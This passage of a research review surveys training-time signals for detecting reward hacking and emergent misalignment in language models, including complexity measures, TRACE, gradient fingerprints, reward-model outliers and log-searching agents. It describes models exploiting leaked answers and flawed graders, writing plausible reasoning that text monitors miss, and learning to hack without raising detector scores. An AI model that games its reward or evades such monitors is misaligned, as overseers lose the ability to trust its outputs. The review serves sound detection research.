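Barez and colleagues describe follow-up work in which George Wang and others computed the LLC for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. Heads with a higher LLC tended to memorize a larger number of common token sequences, while those with a lower LLC tended to follow simple rules such as matching brackets. This version can locate a change inside the network without researchers having to specify in advance what kind of head to look for. So far it has worked only in toy models, and it needs a lot of computation.

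Barez and colleagues consider the evidence for the LLC largely retrospective and add that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happens. Howe's successful forecasts did not use the LLC, so they do not contradict this.

### Syntax in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, on books and Wikipedia. The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. At the start of the drop, some attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. Later in the drop, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. As well as tracking these attention heads, the researchers interfered with the links they formed.

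They dated each sudden change with a formula that finds the sharpest bend in a curve:

bend at t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If accuracy at three successive checkpoints were 55, 56 and 66 per cent, the bend at the middle checkpoint would be 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points. The onset is the step with the largest bend in the whole run, so it can only be identified after the run ends.

Chen and colleagues measured complexity as the intrinsic dimension of the models' representations. It declined for most of training, with a steep fall just before the syntactic heads appeared. It rose between the appearance of those heads and the improvement in grammar, then declined again. Chen and colleagues call this rise a memorization phase, but an alarm that treated rising dimension as memorization would have interrupted training while the models were learning grammar.

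The internal change came fewer than 10,000 steps before the change in behaviour. But the loss began to drop at the same time as the syntactic heads appeared, so anyone watching the loss curve would have known just as early that something was happening, though the heads add information about what it was.

To test whether these heads matter, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attention between grammatically connected words. Models trained with the penalty throughout training never became good at complex grammar, and their final loss was worse. This is stronger evidence than a match in timing. Rewarding the same attention helped at first but hurt the models later.

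Models trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps did better than the unmodified ones, even after both had learned grammar, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The suggested reason is that the syntactic strategy competes with another useful one, which appeared at about step 6,000 in the models with the permanent penalty. Continuing the penalty past that step damaged the models and kept them from acquiring the syntactic heads for a long time. Because the same intervention can help or harm depending on its timing, a team could not decide what to do from a correct alarm alone.

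### Routing paths in a 7-billion-parameter model

Larger models are harder to analyse in this detail, but with some designs researchers can record which parts of the model process each token. A mixture-of-experts model has several subnetworks, called experts, in each layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) tracked the router's choices across ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 training texts from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

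They computed two measures.

- Path distance compares two texts. For each text, it lists the most heavily used experts in every layer, then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. The lists 3, 9, 4 and 3, 7, 4 are one substitution apart.
- Path consistency concerns a single text. It measures how similar the router's choices are from one layer to the next, using the vectors that represent the experts.

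Early in training, nearly all texts took the same route, so path distance was low. It rose as the model learned to fit individual texts, then fell again as related texts came to share routes. Consistency also increased, and both trends continued after the loss on those texts had levelled off. Distance fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the last layer. Distance between mathematics texts and code did not fall, which suggests that the model was sharing routes among related texts and not simply using fewer experts overall.

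Li and colleagues propose the two measures, distance and consistency, as a way to monitor generalization without a test set. Both correlated strongly with test accuracy, between −0.93 and −0.98 for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. The correlation for validation loss changed sign, ranging from −0.58 to 0.55.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Over such a period, almost anything that changes steadily will correlate with accuracy, including the number of training steps, which the comparison leaves out. A better test would be whether the measures can identify a checkpoint at which accuracy stalls or falls.

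The claim that the measures show a move from memorization to generalization also depends on an unusual definition. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stays close to its value at the final checkpoint. Nobody can apply this rule until training ends. The model also sees most texts only about once, so it can reach a low loss on a text before training on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model does this by combining things it learned elsewhere. That is closer to generalization than to memorization in the sense relevant to training failures.

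A theorem in the same paper links simpler routing to a tighter bound on error, but it assumes a one-layer model with a fixed router, so it doesn't cover the observed process, in which the routes change.

### Representation geometry from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used a measure that works for any language model. They passed about 10,000 texts through each checkpoint, collected the final layer's activations at the last token, and computed the effective rank. If p is the share of the total variation that lies along each direction, then

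effective rank = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

If one of four directions accounts for 70 per cent of the variation and the others for 10 per cent each, the effective rank is about 2.6 instead of 4.

In the OLMo-2 and Pythia families of open models, effective rank went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily. The rank collapsed at the start, when the models produced repetitive text, then grew two- to threefold, and finally declined. These phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, although the largest run studied in detail, OLMo-2 7B, showed signs of further rises and falls late in training.

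Towards the end of the expansion, the models' predictions matched short word sequences in the training data most closely. The study calls this distributional memorization, and measures it by comparing the model's probabilities with those from a program that finds the longest matching passage in the training data and counts what came next. On the quiz questions, 89 per cent of the matches were five tokens or shorter, so the measure mostly reflects knowledge of common phrases. Accuracy on those questions rose mainly during the later decline in rank, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved during both phases.

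A simplified model reproduced all three phases when some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer internal dimensions than tokens. When either condition was missing, the final decline disappeared. Both conditions are normal in language models, so the rise and fall need not mean that anything has gone wrong.

Li and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three kinds of further training. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. It fell during reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

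After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems than the model it started from when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, it has a 15 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 256. A model that concentrates on its most reliable methods can lose these rare successes while improving on ordinary tests.

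A falling effective rank could therefore be a sign of less varied answers. It is not evidence of reward hacking, because it fell in this run, where the reward was for correct answers. An alarm for hacking based on effective rank would have to distinguish an unusual fall from a normal one, and a single run is not enough to establish what is normal.

Measures that cover only the strongest directions would miss most of what the model uses. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten directions in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 84 to 23 per cent. Removing only those ten made almost no difference to accuracy. They describe their findings as primarily correlational, so the results do not show that the changes in rank cause the changes in ability.

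### Runs without planted failures

These studies don't show how often a complexity measure would detect a training failure, because none of them deliberately introduced memorized errors, a shortcut or a flawed reward. The LLC study does give some idea of the false alarms. Each of its five language-model runs with different seeds had at least four stage boundaries, so an alarm at every boundary would have gone off at least 20 times, although none of the runs had a known failure.

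A team could try to learn the normal sequence and raise an alarm only when a run departs from it. This would require many healthy runs of the same training recipe, but a large model may have only one. Barez and colleagues note that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in repeated runs, but that some runs differ substantially. Even a clear departure would therefore not prove a failure.

Observation alone cannot establish that an internal change causes a change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested for causation by suppressing the syntactic heads. Barez and colleagues describe a similar test by Olsson and others, who changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned it earlier. Another option is to restart training several times from the same checkpoint, changing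 one factor each time. None of the studies of routing paths or representation geometry in large models did this during pretraining.

### The gradient norm and harmful fine-tuning

Researchers can test early warning measures on emergent misalignment, because they can produce this failure by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples. The gradient norm is an obvious alternative to measures of complexity. It is the overall size of the gradient, and is large when small changes to the weights would change the loss a lot.

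In 2025, Arnold and Lörch studied the change by tracking several properties of the models' answers, each described in plain English. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, reports that they found the behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm. Truong treats the peak as an early warning, but Truong's theory about how long the delay lasts is a conjecture.

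A peak in the gradient norm is identifiable only after the norm starts to fall, which shortens the lead time. The norm can also peak for harmless reasons, such as a change in the learning rate or a batch of unusual examples. Measuring how often this happens would require a set of harmless fine-tuning runs.

A later paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but the changes in gradient norm were inconsistent and did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The misalignment was also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The order that Arnold and Lörch observed may therefore hold for only some fine-tuning recipes.

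A more specific internal measure has done better. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks how far a model's activations move along seven directions chosen for their relevance to alignment. Across 468 checkpoints of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the measure missed 1.8 per cent of the misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the others. These rates are per checkpoint, so a healthy run with 50 checkpoints would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower that chance.

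The paper also compared harmful fine-tuning with a matched harmless version and found that both could move the activations a long way. Only the pattern across the seven directions distinguished them. Most complexity measures capture only how much a model has changed, so they would not have separated the two. The paper's method requires choosing in advance which traits to look for, and it may need recalibration for new training conditions.

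Testing a model's behaviour during training is a strong alternative to measuring its complexity. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps during 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. On average, the models had completed 93 per cent of their learning on the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. To improve on behavioural tests, an internal signal would have to reduce the number of tests needed or detect misalignment that the test questions miss.

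### What the measures cost

Testing a model's behaviour frequently during a long training run takes a lot of computation. For example, Li, Fan and Zhou had to fine-tune each OLMoE checkpoint to follow instructions before they could test it on benchmarks. The internal measures don't require this fine-tuning, but some need much more computation than others.

| Measure | Computation | Main restriction |
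|---|---|---|
| LLC | About 200 GPU-hours for the checkpoints of one 3-million-parameter model; about 2 TPU-hours per run with fewer chains | Sampling needs tuning |
| Full Hessian | Grows with the square of the number of parameters | Misses nearly flat directions |
| Intrinsic dimension | One pass through the model per text, then distances between neighbours | Depends on the texts chosen |
| Routing paths | Almost nothing beyond running the model on sample texts | Only for mixture-of-experts models |
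| Effective rank of representations | About 10,000 texts per checkpoint; grows with the square of the number of internal dimensions | Depends on the layer and texts chosen |
| Gradient norm | Almost nothing, since training already computes the gradient | Does not measure complexity |

Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, the full procedure would take about 470,000 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the version with fewer chains would take about 4,700 TPU-hours. A team could use less compute by measuring fewer checkpoints, but it would notice changes later.

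## Reinforcement-learning experiments: complexity and effort as signs of reward hacking

Early evidence of reward hacking consisted mostly of isolated examples. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied it systematically in four simulated environments: traffic control, social-distancing rules during an epidemic, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and scored each agent on the true reward as well.

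In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell sharply at some level of capability. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Larger networks raised the average speed but made the average commute longer. The proxy and true rewards were still strongly correlated in most of the environments, so checking for a high correlation would have given a team little protection.

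Pan and colleagues found the sharp falls by comparing networks of different sizes, not by following one network through training. They did vary training time in the Atari game, where the true reward first rose with the proxy and then declined. A sharp fall across sizes does not show that hacking will appear suddenly within a run, and it cannot be used to test for critical slowing down, which requires a series of measurements on one system. Simulated reward curves would not show whether critical slowing down precedes hacking either, because whoever writes the simulation decides whether stability weakens before the fall.

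Pan and colleagues also proposed a detection task, in which a detector receives a trusted policy (a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions) and decides whether another policy is acceptable. Their detectors compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same situations. On the scale where 0.5 is chance, the average difference scored up to 0.89 on one traffic task, but only 0.45 or 0.60 on the epidemic task, depending on the formula. The range of the differences scored 0.88 on the epidemic task and 0.57 on another traffic task. The epidemic task had only 13 policies, so a score of 0.88 means the detector ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly. Leaving out policies whose status was ambiguous also made detection easier.

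A detector of this kind measures how differently a policy acts from the trusted one, not how complex the policy is. It can't distinguish hacking from improvement, because a much better policy will also act differently. Several later signals have the same limitation, while others measure how complex a policy is or how much work it does to get its reward.

### The LLC and effective rank of a policy

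To apply the LLC to a policy, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replaced the loss with regret:

regret = best achievable expected reward − the policy's expected reward

If the best policy earns 0.9 per episode on average and the current one earns 0.6, the regret is 0.3. They then treated an episode with regret g as if its probability were proportional to e^(−g), which puts rewards into the form that Bayesian inference requires.

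The agent also produces its own data, so episodes from earlier in training come from earlier policies. A plain average of their regret would describe those policies instead of the one under study. Elliott and colleagues therefore weight each episode by how likely the policy under study is to produce it, relative to the policy that did. If the earlier policy chose the recorded actions with probability 0.2 and the policy under study would choose them with probability 0.4, the episode counts double.

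With these changes they proved a version of the free-energy formula for n episodes:

free energy = n × regret + LLC × log n

As in supervised learning, the favoured solution switches from a simple one to a more complex one as the number of episodes, n, grows. The switch comes when n / log n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret. For example, if the more complex policy's LLC is 200 higher and its regret is 0.05 lower, n / log n has to reach 4,000, which happens at about 43,000 episodes.

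The main theorem requires that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. That holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but not in many games of chance. The theorem also describes Bayesian inference, whose relation to gradient descent is as unsettled in reinforcement learning as it is in ordinary training.

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on an 11-by-11 grid, where an agent earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for reaching it quickly. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agents went through three stages. The LLC figures are averages over 25 runs.

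| Stage | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads directly for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret went down in steps while the LLC went up in steps, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". This is good evidence that the LLC tracks something real about a policy. However, the LLC rose at the same time as the regret fell, so it gave no advance warning. The wide spread of LLC values in the later stages would also make an absolute threshold hard to set, since an LLC of about 220 could belong to either stage 2 or stage 3. Within stage 3, the LLC drifted downwards although the policy hardly changed, so an alarm for falling complexity could have gone off in runs that had already found the best policy.

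The researchers chose the settings for this experiment to maximize the share of runs that showed both transitions. When later rewards counted for almost as much as immediate ones, some agents skipped stage 2.

None of the three stages was a reward hack. The reward was the intended one, with no separate proxy to exploit, and an agent in stage 2 earned less reward than it could have. Elliott and colleagues compare that stage to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that merely coincides with the intended one in training. If the designer wanted the agent to find the cheese and training had stopped at around checkpoint 2,000, the agent would have gone to the corner instead. Stage 2 is therefore closer to a shortcut than to a reward hack. In earlier work, agents trained with the cheese always in the corner learned only to go there, and such a run would have no later transition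 for the LLC to show.

When the reward is flawed, the formula would use regret on the proxy reward, and the LLC could fall or rise depending on whether the hack was simpler or more complex than doing the task as intended. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a preference for simplicity contributes to reward hacking in language models, for instance when a reward model learns that longer answers are better, but they did not test this. Their experiment also does not show whether the LLC would change before the reward did.

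Effective rank has been studied for longer in reinforcement learning, though not as a sign of reward hacking. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, researchers noticed that the effective rank of a network's last hidden layer often collapsed, and they suspected that this caused poor performance. In 2022, Gulcehre and colleagues tested this on three collections of tasks, including Atari games. They found a direct link between rank and performance only under restricted conditions, and it disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. If low rank does not reliably indicate poor performance on the reward used in training, it is unlikely to reveal a flaw in that reward without further calibration.

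### How early the reasoning earns its reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives another way to estimate how much work an answer took. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task, so a hacking model should be able to earn its reward long before it finishes its reasoning. The length of the reasoning does not reveal this, because the model may write a full, plausible derivation of an answer it already has.

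Their method, TRACE, works as follows.

1. Take a response and cut its reasoning off at several points, such as after 10, 20 and 30 per cent.
2. At each point, make the model give a final answer immediately. For mathematics, sample five such answers.
3. Score the answers with the proxy reward and average the scores.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.

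If a model earns no reward until it has used 10 per cent of its reasoning, and the full reward from then on, the area is about 0.9. If it needs 90 per cent of its reasoning before it can answer, the area is about 0.1. If the reward rises steadily from 0 to 1, the area is 0.5. A response counts as a hack if its area exceeds the model's average before reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. They planted two kinds of loophole: a leaked answer in the prompt and a flaw in the program that checks answers. They labeled each response by testing whether it still earned its reward after they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or repaired the checker.

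The experiments compared TRACE with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is honest. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. TRACE scored over 65 per cent higher than a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics, and over 30 per cent higher than a 32-billion-parameter monitor in programming. In a test on a single 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the monitor about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6, while the monitor scored below 0.1 because the model's explanations looked reasonable even when it had copied the solution.

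An F1 score also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest responses. If half of all responses are hacks, its F1 is 0.8. If only 5 per cent are, as might happen when hacking begins, its F1 is 0.29. A high score on a model that already hacks frequently is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would detect hacking when it first appears.

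The TRACE score stayed flat in models trained without a loophole and rose sharply once a model had started to hack. In mathematics, the single-model test began only after the hacking model's reward had passed that of an honestly trained model. In programming, hacking was already present at the first checkpoint. TRACE detects hacking that a text monitor misses, but these experiments do not show that it can warn of hacking before it starts.

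The clean runs are still a useful control. Reasoning length and a standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point changed in much the same way with and without hacking. TRACE distinguished the two kinds of run better. With a second training algorithm, the honest model's TRACE score went down, which made them easier to separate.

TRACE is the closest counterpart to prediction depth in this setting, and it has the same weakness with easy tasks. A model that becomes good at arithmetic may be able to answer correctly early in its response but keep writing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this overthinking could inflate the score, and they suggest recalibrating the threshold on clean questions, which they left for later work. Because the threshold is an average of the starting model's scores, some of that model's own responses will exceed it unless they all score the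 same. If the starting model already uses the loophole, the threshold will be too high and later hacks may score below it.

Harder loopholes weaken the assumption behind TRACE. When using the leaked answer required one to three steps of calculation, models took longer to start hacking, though all eventually reached nearly full reward. They also wrote out the calculation, which allowed the 72-billion-parameter monitor to catch the hacking. The two methods may therefore complement each other, with TRACE detecting the use of loopholes that need no reasoning and a text monitor detecting the use of those that need some. Neither works if the model stops writing any reasoning, as one 1.5-billion-parameter model did. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalizing high TRACE scores in training would teach models to hack without raising their scores, so a team should probably keep the score out of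 the reward.

They also used the scores to look for an unknown loophole. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked another language model what distinguished the groups, and it identified the planted leak. However, their instructions told the second model that hacked cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment shows that the scores separate the two kinds of response, but it is weak evidence that a team could discover a loophole nobody suspected.

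### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that does not assume hacking is easier than honest work. The method computes a response's gradient with respect to small sets of added weights in the five layers where the activations change most from one layer to the next. The response's fingerprint is this gradient, compressed to 1,024 numbers and scaled to a length of 1 so that only its direction matters.

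An algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model, used in place of a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group. The group with more honest-looking examples is labelled honest, and the other is labelled hacking. Each remaining response gets a hacking score based on its distance from both centres. If its squared distance is 0.2 from the hacking centre and 0.8 from the honest one, the score is e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.65.

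On programming tasks, the fingerprints had an F1 score of around 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a text monitor. On a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The puzzle experiment used a loose definition of reward hacking, since it counted a right answer with faulty reasoning as a hack even if the model had only guessed.

The mathematics results show how performance changed as hacking spread. The table compares sorting responses by fingerprint with sorting them by activations, using the same procedure. Its last column shows how many responses in the hacking group were honest, according to the test with a wrong leaked answer.

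| Training step | F1, fingerprints | F1, activations | Honest responses in the hacking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 34% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.5% |

At the early checkpoints, TRACE scored at most 0.53 and the text monitor at most 0.43. The fingerprints did clearly better, while a team could still act. Even so, about a third of the responses they assigned to the hacking group at steps 5 and 10 were honest. In programming, the errors were mostly hacks assigned to the honest group, where hacks made up between 41 and 45 per cent of the responses.

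The sorting algorithm caused the collapse at step 20. It tends to produce two groups of similar size, but by then more than 90 per cent of responses were hacks. The algorithm also creates a problem before hacking begins, because it still makes two groups when every response is honest, and the naming rule still labels one of them the hacking group. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the period when hacking was present but not yet dominant, so their results include neither a lead time nor a false alarm rate for healthy runs. A team could let the expert reject both labels when the two groups look equally honest, but the alarm would then depend on someone reading responses.

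The fingerprints did help repair a model. In mathematics, a model trained without a leak solved 48.4 per cent of the test problems honestly, while one that kept training with the leak ended at 5.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues stopped a run at step 10, when honest accuracy was 30.5 per cent, and trained the model further on a selection of its own correct answers. Accuracy rose to 37.1 per cent when fingerprints guided the selection, 35.0 per cent with TRACE and 32.0 per cent with a random selection. Most of the improvement over the run that continued with the leak came from stopping in time, which is the decision an early warning would have to support.

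Fingerprints separate two kinds of response without measuring the complexity of either. They all have the same length and are grouped only by direction, so a hack can stand out whether it is simpler or more complex than honest work. This helps detection, but it means the results do not support the theory that complexity changes when a model begins to hack. Effective rank, which Bathula and Joshi used for wrong labels, would measure complexity if computed on the same gradients. Fingerprinting is also slow, at a reported 2.8 minutes per response on the logic puzzles. At that rate, 1,000 responses would take about 47 hours unless run in parallel.

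### Outliers in a reward model's representation

For open-ended tasks such as conversation, no program can check the answer, so developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and a language model can raise it with features that people do not value, such as length.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that has to compress each answer before scoring it. Its training objective is

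information about the human preference − β × other information about the answer

where β sets how strongly the second term counts. In principle, the compressed representation keeps what matters to people and drops the rest. They noticed that when a language model over-optimized its reward, many of its answers appeared in this representation as outliers, far from the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning.

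Their cluster separation index puts a number on this. It sorts the current model's answers into clusters and finds the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer of the starting model. The index is then

sum over clusters of (number of answers in the cluster × distance)

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 5 = 59.

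In a run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared, and stayed high. Miao and colleagues call the detection timely but acknowledge some latency. They had no independent measure of when the hacking began, so they couldn't measure how far ahead of it the index rose, if at all. To check that the outliers were hacks, they used GPT-4 to label answers against a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, straying from the request and meaningless repetition. A hack with none of these symptoms would have counted as a normal answer.

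The index did not work when Miao and colleagues computed it from the representation inside a standard reward model. Answers were more scattered in that representation, and outliers were often ordinary answers that differed in some harmless way. They think the index works with a compressed reward model because compression removes much of this harmless variation. The index can still monitor a model being trained on a standard reward, as it did in the run with the jump, but this requires training a second, compressed reward model to supply the representation.

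*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced the successor. It replaces ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the starting model's answers vary in each direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction where their standard deviation is 0.1, but as only 0.5 where it is 1. If the starting answers follow a normal distribution, one can calculate the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. An answer is an outlier if that probability is below 1 per cent, and the new measure is the share of answers that are outliers.

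Using Mahalanobis distance corrects a weakness in the original index. In a test on one model, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily under ordinary distance but were clearly separated under Mahalanobis distance. The pattern held for four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In runs with a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and later rose sharply.

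A fixed cut-off of 1 per cent also gives the measure a nominal false alarm rate, which most of the other signals lack. If the assumptions hold, about ten in 1,000 answers from an unchanged model will be outliers. The true rate may be higher, because Miao and colleagues discard the most extreme starting answers to make the rest look more normal, and a tighter reference group makes other answers seem unusual. More importantly, the rate applies only to an unchanged model, and reinforcement learning is supposed to change a model's answers. A useful new style could raise the share of outliers just as a hack would.

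The healthy runs in the study do not settle whether the measure gives false alarms. The share of outliers stayed low in runs that used the compressed reward model, and was lowest when training also penalized Mahalanobis distance. But the measure uses the same distance, so the penalty almost guaranteed a low reading in those runs. A better test would use runs in which answers improved a great deal without any such penalty, and would have people judge the answers independently of the reward model.

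## Comparison with direct checks for reward hacking

Developers who suspect reward hacking can check for it directly, which is easier and more specific than measuring complexity. They can count how often the model cheats in sampled answers, have another model search the training log, question the model about its grader, or compare the training reward with a held-out score. A complexity measure is worth adding only if it gives an earlier warning at the same false alarm rate or detects hacking that these checks miss.

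### How researchers fix the onset

Wang and colleagues used two signals to find when hacking began in their runs with biased judges. The first is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score. An answer with the planted feature earned a bonus of 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of all answers earned it. The second is the share of answers that match fixed text patterns for the shortcut, counted only among answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99.

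They smoothed both signals over five neighbouring steps and took the first step at which both reached their thresholds. The 12 pairs combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent). Neither signal measures whether the clean score has stopped rising, although that is part of their definition of hacking.

Five of the paper's authors also labelled the shortcut as absent, weak or established in 120 answers from four runs, without seeing the training step or the score. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least four agreed on 101. Only one answer received both "absent" and "established". People who know the project can therefore recognize these shortcuts reliably. The audit does not confirm the exact onset, which still depends on the thresholds.

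### Searching the training log

Wang and colleagues used these onsets to test a detector, a language-model agent that searches the log of a finished run. The agent has access to the prompts, answers, marking criteria and overall proxy score, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at several steps, and then narrows the search.

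| Task and planted bias | Reference onset | Range over 12 threshold pairs | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Health, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them in the format run, where the onset is least certain. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor judged three answers at each of 16 fixed steps and could not look back at other steps. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the proxy score did not help.

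These results do not give a lead time, because the agent had the whole log, and answers from long after the onset help it work out what to look for. The model hacked in all six runs, so the results do not give a false alarm rate either. The agent cost about five cents per run, far less than estimating the LLC.

### Questioning the model

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports a lead time. In its main experiments, a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained on an incomplete set of tests, the proxy, while a complete set served as the gold standard. Success on the proxy rose to 0.86, while success on the gold standard peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

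PRIME is the paper's name for an ability with three components. To measure them, the researchers showed each checkpoint a fixed set of solutions and asked about each one. Two other language models scored the replies. The leads in the table are measured back from the start of sustained hacking, at about step 164.

| Component | What the model can do | Crossed 0.25 at step | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
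| Correctness self-assessment | Tell whether a solution does the task | 27 | 137 steps |
| Proxy recognition | Predict whether the proxy will accept it | 47 | 117 steps |
| Exploit reasoning | Identify what the proxy fails to check | 103 | 61 steps |

Self-assessment gives the longest lead time but is probably the least useful signal. A model should also learn to recognize correct code in a healthy run, so an alarm on self-assessment would probably go off in runs where the model never hacks. Reasoning about exploits is more specific to reward hacking.

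The combined score is the share of known cheating solutions for which the model shows all three components. In a comparison of 200 checkpoints from before the onset, the score helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Among checkpoints where the model cheated in fewer than 5 per cent of its answers, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 5 per cent if the score was low and 37 per cent if it was high. Checkpoints with a current hacking rate of 15 to 30 per cent but a low score reached only 25 per cent. Counting cheating answers alone would therefore have ranked these last two groups in the wrong order. But every checkpoint in this test preceded an onset, so the test gives no false alarm rate.

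The score can also stay high after a model has mostly stopped hacking. When the researchers switched a hacking model to the gold reward, its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent while its score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the flawed proxy, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. An alarm set at the paper's threshold of 0.35 would have stayed on throughout the period of training on the gold reward. That would have been a false alarm about the model's current behaviour, though it would have correctly warned that the model would hack again if the loophole reopened.

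PRIME tracks specific knowledge, not complexity. A model could learn what its grader overlooks without noticeably changing its effective rank or LLC, and both can change for many other reasons. However, PRIME's questions require example solutions that pass the proxy and fail the gold tests, so a team must already know of a loophole and have a better test. The best argument for using a complexity measure is that it requires neither.

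Inspecting the model's activations revealed the changes only slightly earlier than questioning the model did. Directions in the activations corresponding to the three components appeared at steps 22, 43 and 96, four to seven steps before the replies changed. The researchers derived those directions from the checkpoint at step 200, so nobody could have used them during the run.

### Probes and simple output checks

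A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In a small 2026 experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned arithmetic from a grader with a planted flaw, and went from never hacking to always hacking in about five steps. A probe separated hacked from honest answers with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance. A plain text comparison was right every time, and a check using only the size of the final number scored 0.98. Before the model began its answer, the probe scored only 0.565.

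The experimenter then changed the grader so that a hack would have to look like honest work. Hacking stayed close to zero and accuracy rose from 78 to 91 per cent. This set-up therefore produced only hacks that were obvious without a probe, and none of the hidden ones that might have justified using one. But a single small model is weak evidence about larger ones, and in the programming experiments with TRACE, the text monitor missed nearly all of the hacking.

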